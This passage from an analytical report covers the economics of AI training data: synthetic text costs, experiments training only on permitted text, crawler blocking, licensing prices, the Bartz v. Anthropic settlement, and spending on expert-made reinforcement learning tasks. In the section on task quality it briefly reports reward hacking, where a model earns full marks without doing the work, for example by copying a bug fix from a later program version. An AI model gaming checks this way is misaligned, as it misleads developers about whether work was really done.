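Training on mathematics carried over almost completely to code, even though the training set contained almost no programming, but only partly to open-ended requests. More checkable data doesn't seem to close that gap, because an earlier model trained on 46 times as many problems from many subjects scored just 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain in checkable subjects came from the first 1,000 prompts, while open-ended answers kept improving as they added more chat requests. The lack of improvement on GPQA also fits the idea that practice improves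 reasoning more than knowledge, though the test has only 198 questions, so its scores are noisy.

Reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation on most of the mathematics tests. When Yin and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate 5,000 worked solutions, its MATH500 score fell to 65.8%, although on hard competition problems it did about as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning. These models had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and reinforcement learning may largely have made them better at using it, so the results don't show that a developer could replace missing pretraining text with mathematical problems. Another model also judged the open-ended answers, and it may share some of the reward model's biases.

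### What synthetic text costs

Generating a token takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training on it. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the generator was so much larger than the student model that generating a token took about nine times as much compute as training on it once. When the student is a frontier model, generating a token takes less compute than training on it, because a small generator can do the rewriting.

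*It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic training set called SYNTH and reports that making the final version took 6,145 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at 20% of their peak speed, or 1/164 of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. The figure leaves out failed attempts and calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied examples for training the generators. Text made with so little compute isn't necessarily useful. When Niklaus and colleagues tested a dataset of the same name, apparently an earlier release, it scored 10.0, against 13.8 for their best web collection.

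Their own dataset has 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 H100 hours to generate with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. An older dataset of 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 H100 hours with a 70-billion-parameter model. At $2 per H100 hour (a round number for illustration), a million tokens costs about 6 cents with the small model and $1.76 with the large one.

This limits what a developer would pay for human text that rewriting can replace. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example costs about $6 per million tokens to train. If a synthetic token from the small generator were as useful as a human one, the developer would pay at most 6 cents per million tokens for the human text. If it took two synthetic tokens to replace one human token, the limit would rise to about $6.12, mostly because using human text would save the developer the cost of training on the second synthetic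 token.

HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book is roughly $55,000 per million tokens for a book of ordinary length. A developer would pay that only for something a model couldn't supply, such as knowledge the model lacks or legal permission to use the book.

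## Experiments that train only on permitted text

The value of permission to a developer depends on how much worse its models would be without the text. The most direct way to measure this is to train the same model twice, with and without the text that a law would put off limits. Researchers have done this for websites that refuse AI crawlers and for Norwegian books and newspapers. Others have trained models only on permitted text.

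### Removing sites that opt out

A site's owner can list unwelcome crawlers in a public file called robots.txt. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and dropped every page whose site refused AI crawlers as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, mostly from news, medical and science sites. They then trained two identical 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other only the permitted pages.

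On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the unrestricted model averaged 42.5% and the restricted one 42.8%. The restricted model's lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, where it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Guessing gives 50% on that test, so the difference may well be noise. On the other nine tests, the restricted model averaged 0.3 points lower. Removing another 1,158 news publishers, which supplied about 4% of the tokens, left the average at 42.6%.

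These tests aren't very sensitive for models this small. Both models scored about 20% on CommonsenseQA, which is what random guessing would score with five answers to each question. On Pinocchio, another set of factual questions, the restricted model did noticeably worse with facts from tables and lists, and with false claims written to mislead.

Neither model was short of text, since each run needed only about 2% of the roughly 4.5 trillion tokens in the permitted collection. The experiment therefore tests whether the missing pages were unusually valuable, but doesn't measure the effect of having less text. The Chinchilla formula suggests that this effect is tiny. A developer that was using all its text, with the compute-optimal balance of model size and data, could make up for losing 8% of the text with a model 9% larger and almost no extra compute. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year,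 the same loss would make public text run out about five weeks sooner.

### The gap in medicine

Fan and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer gets the restricted text late in training. They took the model trained only on permitted pages, after 1.6 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 billion. Some runs used only permitted pages, while others added back pages from the largest refusing sites in one field. Adding news, mathematics or science pages made no consistent difference. Adding medical pages raised the score on PubMedQA, a test about biomedical research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%.

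These results allow a rough conversion into compute. Training on 1.7 trillion permitted tokens instead of 100 billion, a 17-fold increase, raised the PubMedQA score by 4.0 points. If every doubling of training adds the same number of points, closing the 1.6-point gap with permitted text alone would take

17^(1.6/4.0) = 3.1

times as much compute. On the health and science questions, the gap is 2.4 points and the 17-fold increase added 3.0 points, so the same calculation gives about 10 times as much compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would be a delay of 8 to 17 months, though only in medicine. The developer would also need 5 to 16 trillion tokens, more than the permitted collection held. It would probably do better to buy the medical pages, which came to about 10 billion tokens.

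Even this rough estimate is doubtful. The PubMedQA scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which fits a test of 500 questions, so the whole gap is eight questions. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens, adding the medical pages lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points. Fan and colleagues added the pages in their natural proportion, which works out at only about 0.2% of the text in the final stage, and it would be surprising if so little text made such a difference.

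The experiment doesn't settle whether the gap widens with compute. Fan and colleagues report that the Pinocchio gap became less prominent with longer training. But on Pinocchio's health and science questions, the benefit of adding medical pages grew from 0.6 points in the shorter run to 2.4 in the longer one. With only one run at each length, either trend could be due to chance.

### Copies on permitted pages

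Removing a publisher's site doesn't remove everything the publisher wrote. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a 50-word passage with a page from the New York Times. These made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the permitted one, so about three quarters of the matches remained. For Medical Xpress, a health news site, about nine tenths remained. Some of these copies are probably legitimate, since Medical Xpress republishes university press releases. Others were newspaper articles on personal blogs that hadn't blocked crawlers.

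Removing the news sites may have done so little harm because other sites had republished their articles. The result therefore applies to a rule that works site by site. If a law let publishers withdraw an article wherever it had been copied, developers would lose more text, and probably more of the facts in it.

The unrestricted collection also left out data that a frontier developer might use. It contained only web pages from Common Crawl, which already skips sites that refuse it at the time of crawling. More owners could opt out after January 2025, and their sites might be harder to replace.

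A small model may also have too little capacity to show how much a larger one would lose from training only on permitted text. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles. The unrestricted model got 28.9% right and the restricted one 27.5%, so neither did much better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far more capable model, got 89.8%.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

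The web experiments leave out books, which is a large omission. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) studied books directly, because the Norwegian government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. The National Library of Norway had digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers.

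The team trained one 7-billion-parameter model on each of two collections. The base collection had 40 billion words and excluded copyrighted books and newspapers controlled by publishers. The extended collection included them and had 82 billion words. Both models trained on about 260 billion tokens, or roughly three passes through the base collection and two through the extended one. On tests of nine skills, the base model's scores totaled 414 and the extended model's totaled 442, a gain of 6.7%.

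Copyrighted text may not account for all of the improvement, because the extended model also had more unrestricted text. About 27 billion of the 42 billion extra words were restricted books and newspapers. Most of the rest was web text, code and Wikipedia, which the team added partly to keep the balance between languages.

To separate the effects of each type of text, de la Rosa and colleagues trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on each one. The table shows the change in the total and the scores for three of the nine skills.

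| Text added | Total score | Norwegian language | Translation | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 414 | 38.3 | 41.6 | 41.1 |
| Newspapers | +6.4% | 58.2 | 52.9 | 41.6 |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% | 52.5 | 38.9 | 41.1 |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% | 54.5 | 40.5 | 41.9 |
| Fiction books | −1.4% | 41.2 | 37.3 | 39.7 |
| Translated books | −1.1% | 43.6 | 37.0 | 41.0 |

Newspapers helped most with using Norwegian correctly and translating it, and hardly at all with facts about the world. Fiction lowered the total score but made the model's own writing more varied, which few of the tests could detect. The training specifications list no control model trained for 10,000 more steps on the base text, so some of the gains may come from longer training. Oddly, newspapers alone raised the translation score by 11 points, while newspapers with nonfiction books lowered it slightly.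 Differences of a few points between types of text seem too unreliable for deciding how much each author should be paid.

Training on about 5,000 instructions with good answers reduced the advantage of copyrighted text from 6.7% to 2.9%. When the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, the advantage was only 0.6%, and both models beat the ones trained from scratch. But Mistral's developer hasn't disclosed the model's training data, which may include similar copyrighted works. A developer that starts from such a model may therefore benefit indirectly from restricted text.

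This gap can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute, because the team trained all the main models for the same number of steps. After seeing the results, some owners of the text objected to the release of the base model, so the team removed about a billion words of newspaper text and trained new models, which performed about as well.

### Models built from permitted text

Fan and colleagues used any page whose owner hadn't refused. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) were much stricter in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collecting only text that was in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. Their 30 sources include research papers, government documents, old books, code and transcribed videos. They left out text written by models because it's unclear whether a developer can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

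Kandpal and colleagues compared the Common Pile with other datasets by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. FineWeb, a carefully filtered but unlicensed web collection, gave the best results on most tests. The Common Pile model came first on MMLU and on ARC, a test of school science, but was significantly worse at everyday reasoning on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because openly licensed text includes few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile model still beat the models trained on three earlier collections of open text on every test.

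They also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's Llama 1 7B, on more than half of the tests. It was much better at code but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 7B, although they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to train it. The models used for comparison date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since become better at filtering web text. The comparison with FineWeb is therefore a fairer measure of how much the licence rule lowers performance.

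*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a smaller successor to the 7-billion-parameter Comma. TinyComma has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It performed best among openly licensed models of its size, but trailed both Comma and the models trained on unlicensed text.

The largest test of training on permitted text is Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers applied websites' opt-outs as of January 2025 to web crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages, leaving enough to train each model on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models come close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. Those models differ from Apertus in their data,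 languages and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the opt-outs.

Better training methods more than made up for the lost text. In a test with 3 billion parameters, Hernández-Cano and colleagues matched the training loss of a standard design with 30% to 40% fewer tokens. Losing 8% of the text is therefore a small setback compared with ordinary technical progress, although an unrestricted developer could use the same methods and keep its advantage. The Apertus team also left about 2% of tokens out of the training objective, which makes it hard for a model to recite a passage word for word. This reduces copying without removing whole documents from the training data.

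Developers can also combine free text with a small amount of licensed text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes a model that gets 1.3% of its first-phase training tokens from a commercially licensed German corpus. The rest is openly available, meaning anyone can obtain it, but not every author has necessarily agreed to its use.

### How much text each rule leaves

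All these models were trained with far less compute than frontier models. Apertus 70B took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. The larger Comma model took about a six-thousandth of that estimate, and Fan and colleagues' longest run took about a thirty-thousandth. At these scales, permitted text can be enough under either rule, so the experiments don't show what happens when a developer runs out of it.

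An open-licence rule could bring that point much closer, though an opt-out rule like the one in January 2025 would hardly move it. The Common Pile holds 7.6 terabytes of text before filtering, or about 1.9 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token. It doesn't contain every openly licensed document, but a compute-optimal run the size of Grok 4 would use about 41 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many.

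Four passes through the Common Pile would help about as much as 7 trillion tokens of fresh text, leaving a sixfold shortfall. According to the two Chinchilla fits, a developer could make up the rest with a larger model, but training it would take 14 to 50 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of about 20 to 29 months. Synthetic data or purchased licences could shorten the delay, while overfitting could make such a large model perform worse than the formula predicts.

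## What developers pay for existing text

A developer that wants text that isn't freely available can license it, take it without permission, or find a cheaper copy of the same text. Anthropic has done the last two with books, and a lawsuit has made much of what it did public. For web text, most of the evidence is about how fast owners have restricted access and what they hope to charge.

### How free access has narrowed

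The best-known measurement is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that studies where training data comes from. The group audited 14,000 websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three widely used collections of web text. The sample included the roughly 4,000 sites that supplied the most tokens and 10,000 others chosen at random. The group used an internet archive to track each site's robots.txt file and terms of service monthly from January 2016 to April 2024.

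In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these collections came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%. The 20% to 33% range that Nature reported applies only to the biggest sites. Among the news sites in that group, the share rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

Most developers lost less than these figures suggest, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only one crawler. The owners of the biggest sites in C4 had closed 25.9% of tokens to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic and 4.1% to Meta. Longpre and colleagues also found that 45% to 55% of all tokens came from sites whose terms of service restricted use of the data. Few crawlers follow terms of service, but a court might take them into account.

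According to one forecast, owners would close another 2% to 4% of tokens by April 2025. That is consistent with a result from Fan and colleagues, who had to remove 8% of a different collection when they applied the January 2025 opt-outs.

News publishers have gone furthest in blocking AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking them rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites block them, according to figures collected in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026). A developer that respects the blocks therefore gets a worse selection of news. By January 2026, 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler, according to *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026).

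Blocking is less common on the rest of the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites a finding that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), the rate was over 14% for news and entertainment sites but only 4% for shopping sites. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reports in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) that 12.7% of sites block AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% block all bots. Even if these two groups of sites held 40% of all usable text, losing them would bring the forecast shortage only about seven months closer, with training sets growing 2.4-fold a year.

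Owners also have a reason not to block AI crawlers, because doing so may reduce their traffic. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking them. Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks one may also disappear from search results.

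### Charging crawlers at the door

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, has built a way to charge crawlers instead of refusing them. Under its pay-per-crawl scheme, a crawler that requests a page receives a price and a standard web code meaning "payment required", and can then pay or leave. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) still described the scheme as a closed beta in September 2026.

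Even a small price per page adds up. An average web page has about 7,000 bytes of text, or 1,750 tokens, so one cent a page works out at

$0.01 / 1,750 tokens = $5.70 per million tokens

This price is almost the same as the $6 of compute needed to train the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example on a million tokens. At this price, a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, 33 trillion tokens, would cost about $190 million. But a developer that pays to crawl a page can keep the copy and train on it again, so the charge is closer to a one-time fee than a fee for each training run.

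Cloudflare may be losing interest in charging per crawl. According to PPC Land, it announced in July 2026 that it was moving towards paying publishers when an AI system uses their content in an answer. Under that approach, sites are paid when an assistant looks up their pages and uses them, but apparently not when a model is trained on them. RSL (Really Simple Licensing), an open standard that publishers and web companies launched in 2025, lets a site post machine-readable terms for both kinds of use, including a fee per crawl or per answer. Posting terms doesn't enforce them, so the site still needs some way to keep out crawlers that don't pay.

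Default settings may affect access more than prices do. For domains that have joined its network since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks training crawlers from pages with advertisements unless the owner chooses otherwise. The block therefore covers sites whose owners have never thought about AI training.

### How often crawlers ignore the rules

A robots.txt file is only a request. Digiday reports that TollBit, a company that sells licensing and bot monitoring to publishers, found that AI bots ignored an explicit refusal in 30% of their visits in the last quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2026, TollBit reported that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified in Europe had reached forbidden pages. The first figure is a share of visits and the second is a share of bots, so the lower number doesn't show that compliance improved.

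The TollBit figures also show little about training, because neither isolates the crawlers that collect training data. A page fetcher opens a page because a user has just asked a question, and PPC Land notes that OpenAI and Perplexity both claim robots.txt may not apply in that case. Anthropic says that all its bots obey the file. OpenAI has a separate crawler for training and tells site owners they can use robots.txt to keep their pages out of training. Some companies have also hidden their crawling. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare caught Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had refused its declared one.

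If training crawlers ignored refusals as often as page fetchers seem to, the audit would greatly overstate how much text developers had lost. A legal duty to obey opt-outs could then take away text that developers are still using.

### What licences cost

Licensing deals rarely come with a token count, so a price per token needs some guesswork. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit had told investors that it held more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments. If a post averages 100 tokens and a comment 40, this comes to about 740 billion tokens, and the price is

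$60 million / 740 billion tokens = $81 per million tokens

for each year of access.

News costs more. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth over $250 million across five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. The Journal later reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. If News Corp's archive holds 20 million articles of 1,000 tokens each, and the Times's holds 10 million, each deal costs $2,000 to $2,500 per million tokens a year. These archive sizes are rough assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

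Both news deals also let the buyer show the publisher's material to users, so only part of the price is for training. A buyer that had already collected the archive from old crawls may instead be paying for new articles and legal safety. Sellers have started to separate training rights from other uses. Lorica describes an academic publisher that lets AI research tools look things up in its books but explicitly withholds the right to train on them.

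For books, the clearest figure is still HarperCollins's price, about $55,000 per million tokens if a book has 90,000 tokens (some 72,000 words).

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic paid nothing for most of its first books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. The company later downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of buying books.

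By 2024 Anthropic had become uneasy about training on pirated books. It hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences but didn't pursue the matter. Instead, he and his team bought printed books in bulk, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

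The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic argued that its copying was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he found that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated books, and he sent that part of the case to trial.

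The authors also argued that training without payment would destroy a growing market for training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop but held that the Copyright Act doesn't entitle authors to profit from it. If other courts agree, a US developer that lawfully obtains a copy of a book will owe its author nothing for training on it. But the ruling comes from one trial court, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if Claude had reproduced the authors' work for users.

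According to the order, Anthropic could also have trained without books, but would have had to spend more on staff writers, on engineers to improve weaker examples, and on energy for extra training. Anthropic had concluded that books were the most cost-effective route to a leading model. It tested what happened when it trained on more, fewer and different books. Those tests provide the evidence needed to value the books, but Anthropic withdrew a spreadsheet showing what went into its training mixes.

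Anthropic settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works, so the payment averages $3,109 a work before legal fees and costs. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. A book qualified only if it had a standard book number and its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time, so most of the seven million pirated copies earned their owners nothing. (Some of those copies were duplicates.)

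At 90,000 tokens a book, the listed works contain about 43 billion tokens, and the price is

$1.5 billion / 43 billion tokens = $35,000 per million tokens

Training the trillion-parameter model on the same million tokens costs $6 in compute, so the settlement cost nearly 6,000 times as much as training on the books once. Spread over all seven million pirated copies, the settlement comes to about $2,400 per million tokens, which is still 400 times the compute cost.

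The settlement is a poor guide to a book's value as training data, because both sides were bargaining over the penalty for piracy. That penalty ranges from a usual minimum of $750 a work to a maximum of $150,000, or from $360 million to $72 billion for the whole list. An Anthropic lawyer quoted in *Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026) said the company had settled over "how some materials were acquired, not whether we could use them". The agreement covers only past copying and training, and gives Anthropic no licence for the future.

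### The second-hand route

Anthropic called its plan to buy and scan books Project Panama. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's finding, from court papers unsealed in January 2026, that the company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year. The exact figures are not public. Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, puts the number of English-language books at possibly a million or more. A plausible cost is $5 to $25 a book, or $55 to $280 per million tokens.

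| Text | Reported payment | Assumed size | Dollars per million tokens | What the payment buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used print books | $5 to $25 a book (estimate) | 90,000 tokens a book | 55 to 280 | A paper copy to cut up and scan |
| Reddit (Google) | $60 million a year | 740 billion tokens | 81 a year | Training and live access |
| New York Times (Amazon) | $20 million to $25 million a year | 10 billion tokens | 2,000 to 2,500 a year | Training and display |
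| News Corp (OpenAI) | $250 million over five years | 20 billion tokens | 2,500 a year | Training and display |
| Bartz settlement (Anthropic) | $3,109 a work | 90,000 tokens a book | 35,000 | An end to claims over past copying |
| HarperCollins (Microsoft) | $5,000 a title | 90,000 tokens a book | 55,000 | Training |

A licensed book costs 200 to 1,000 times as much as a used one, though a model can learn the same words from either. The price of a book evidently depends far more on its legal treatment than on its usefulness in training. If US law continues to allow scanning, publishers will find it hard to charge much for ordinary printed books. They can still charge for works hard to find on paper, clean digital files, and rights that a used copy doesn't include, such as showing passages to users.

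Scanning books could add a useful amount of text but would not delay a shortage for long. In 2010 Google estimated that the world had about 130 million different books. At 90,000 tokens each, they would hold about 12 trillion tokens, and at $10 each they would cost $1.3 billion, less than the settlement. Adding them to the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good web text would delay the forecast shortage by only about seven weeks. The books' quality might matter more than their quantity, since Anthropic wanted them to teach Claude to write well. But according to one of its documents, quoted by Friedman, the company valued having every book more than having a smaller number of acclaimed works.

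### The cost of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel estimate that paying people to write a model's training data from scratch would cost about $1,700 per million tokens, or $150 for a whole novel. At that rate, GPT-4's data would have cost about 300 times as much as its training. For DeepSeek-V3 the ratio was 6,000, well outside their usual range of 10 to 1,000, mainly because DeepSeek trained its model so cheaply. Kandpal and Raffel deliberately assumed low wages and fast typing to avoid overstating the cost.

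Market prices need not match Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, because the owner of a finished work may lose very little by selling a licence. The most a buyer will pay depends on how much worse its model would be without the text, or on the price of the nearest substitute. HarperCollins's price is about 32 times the estimate and the price of a used book is less than a fifth of it, and neither depends much on how long the author spent writing.

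The scaling-law calculation roughly estimates what ordinary web text is worth to a developer. A developer with plenty of text would pay nothing for another average token, because enlarging the model would help just as much for the same compute. In a fairly severe shortage, where the developer had only 40% of the text it wanted, the published Chinchilla constants imply that it would pay about as much for an extra token as for the compute to train on it. For a trillion-parameter model, that is about $6 per million tokens. Text with rare knowledge could be worth much more, and a developer that can use good synthetic text would pay less.

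The size of a levy therefore depends heavily on the benchmark price. On a training set of 33 trillion tokens, a levy based on Kandpal and Raffel's estimate would come to about $56 billion, and one based on the HarperCollins price would come to $1.8 trillion. Hardly any developer could pay either amount, so a levy at either rate would effectively ban training on most web text and raise little for writers. A levy of $6 per million tokens would raise about $200 million from the same training set, and developers would probably pay it.

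Kandpal and Raffel suggest paying writers a share of a model's revenue, so that developers don't need the money before they have something to sell. They also discuss an objection to paying writers at all, which is that a programmer who learns from a blog post and earns a promotion doesn't owe the blogger part of the raise. A developer that copies billions of pages to build a competing product is in a rather different position, but the comparison shows that the cost of producing a text doesn't by itself determine what a reader owes for it.

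### Who can afford to pay

At current prices, licences are a modest cost for a leading developer. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or $500 million of compute at 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A developer that bought access to Reddit, News Corp and the New York Times at the reported prices would pay about $130 million a year. Taking that money from a budget for one run of Grok 4's size each year would cause a one-time delay of about ten weeks, assuming compute grows fivefold a year. The real delay would be shorter, because such companies spend on much more than one training run. The Bartz settlement cost about three times as much as Grok 4's compute, but less than 1% of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation at around the time it settled.

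For smaller developers, data can cost far more than compute. Training a model like Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens takes about $720,000 of compute at the same rate. One licence at $20 million a year would cost 28 times as much, and scanning a million used books at $10 each would cost 14 times as much. Paying one cent a page for all 15 trillion tokens would cost $86 million. Training a model about four times as large on 650 billion tokens would cut that charge to under $4 million, but the larger model would cost about four times as much to run.

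Blocking may also hurt small developers more, even though site owners target the best-known companies. In the study behind Tobitt's report, 75% of the leading news sites blocked Common Crawl and 62% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI can offer to pay a publisher that refuses its crawler, but a university group that relies on Common Crawl usually loses the pages.

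## What developers pay for new data made by experts, and how much progress depends on it

Licences and scanned books only give developers work that already exists. Developers usually have to pay experts to make anything else. AI companies now buy a great deal of this expert-made data, and well-informed people disagree about how much it has contributed to recent progress.

### What the money buys

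The simplest product is a worked answer. A lawyer drafts a contract or a banker builds a spreadsheet, and the model learns to imitate it. For tasks with no single right answer, an expert can write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and another model uses it to score attempts. The most elaborate product is a reinforcement learning environment, which is software where a model practises tasks that each have an instruction and a way to grade the result. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at startups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter, give the example of a copy of Airbnb's website. The model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a program checks its answer.

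Buyers and sellers rarely publish prices, but the people Barber and Denain spoke to gave fairly consistent ranges. (The figure for ordinary websites comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis.)

| What the developer buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
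| A contract with one vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

A developer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of data as for data the vendor can also sell to rivals. A vendor would need about that much to make up for losing three or four other customers.

None of these prices is large for a leading developer. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, a hundred copies cost $2 million. Developers also reuse the copies to train later models.

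Tasks stop being useful sooner than environments do, because a model learns little from a task it always fails or always passes. The developers who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one would consider dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. As a model improves, it needs harder tasks, so the developer has to keep buying new ones.

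Good tasks are also hard to make in large numbers. The most common worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets full marks without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may find the fix in a later version of the program. One founder said that finding experts wasn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. If so, a developer that doubled its budget might get far fewer than twice as many useful tasks.

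### What a task costs to use

The price of a task is only part of the expense, because the model has to attempt it many times. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per training run, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the compute costs $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay more for better tasks, since a bad task wastes expensive compute. Mechanize sells tasks, so it benefits if developers believe this.

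The $15 looks more like a retail price than a developer's compute cost. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At that ratio, the compute for a task would cost $360. On Redwood Research's blog, an estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task drew the objection that it was 10 to 100 times too low, because a run might need about 10,000 attempts. But a run normally spreads its attempts over many tasks, so the objection probably overstates the cost of each task.

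A task's price matters less when the task needs more compute. Suppose a law or a shortage of experts raised the price of a task from $1,000 to $2,000. The total cost of using the task would rise by 29% if the compute cost $2,400, and by 74% if it cost $360.

In programming, developers can avoid most of the expense. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated method that starts with 450,000 changes people had proposed to public programs on GitHub. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the change and passes after it, and no other test breaks. This and other filters leave 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the original changes. Another method creates tasks by having a model put new bugs into working programs. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million.

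Programmers publish their work on GitHub, record how they changed it and write tests for it. Few other professions have anything similar. An insurance company, for example, does none of this with its claims. Barber and Denain report that ordinary office work is one of the fastest-growing parts of the market, as you would expect if developers pay mainly for data they can't get from public records.

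### Estimates of total spending

In *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), Will Depue put total spending on data vendors at about $7 billion a year. He doesn't break the figure down, but he mentions a rumour that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, has revenue of $2 billion. Kourabi and Patel thought that Surge, a large competitor, was making close to $1 billion a year in January. The other $4 billion would have to go to firms such as Turing and Handshake and to dozens of environment startups, nearly all of which had fewer than 20 employees at the start of the year.

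Depue's figure covers what vendors charge, so it includes their profits and overheads. It leaves out data that developers make themselves, which may be a growing share of the total. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins, and that xAI has hired its own tutors from the start.

The best-known figure for a single company comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Anthropic's actual spending isn't public.

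### What the accounts allow

Company accounts limit how high the true figures can be. Epoch AI broke down costs at Anthropic, using press reports, and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using their stock market prospectuses. The table is in millions of dollars.

| Company and period | Total costs | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 9,700 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 (with other) | |
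| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 314 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 312 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 |

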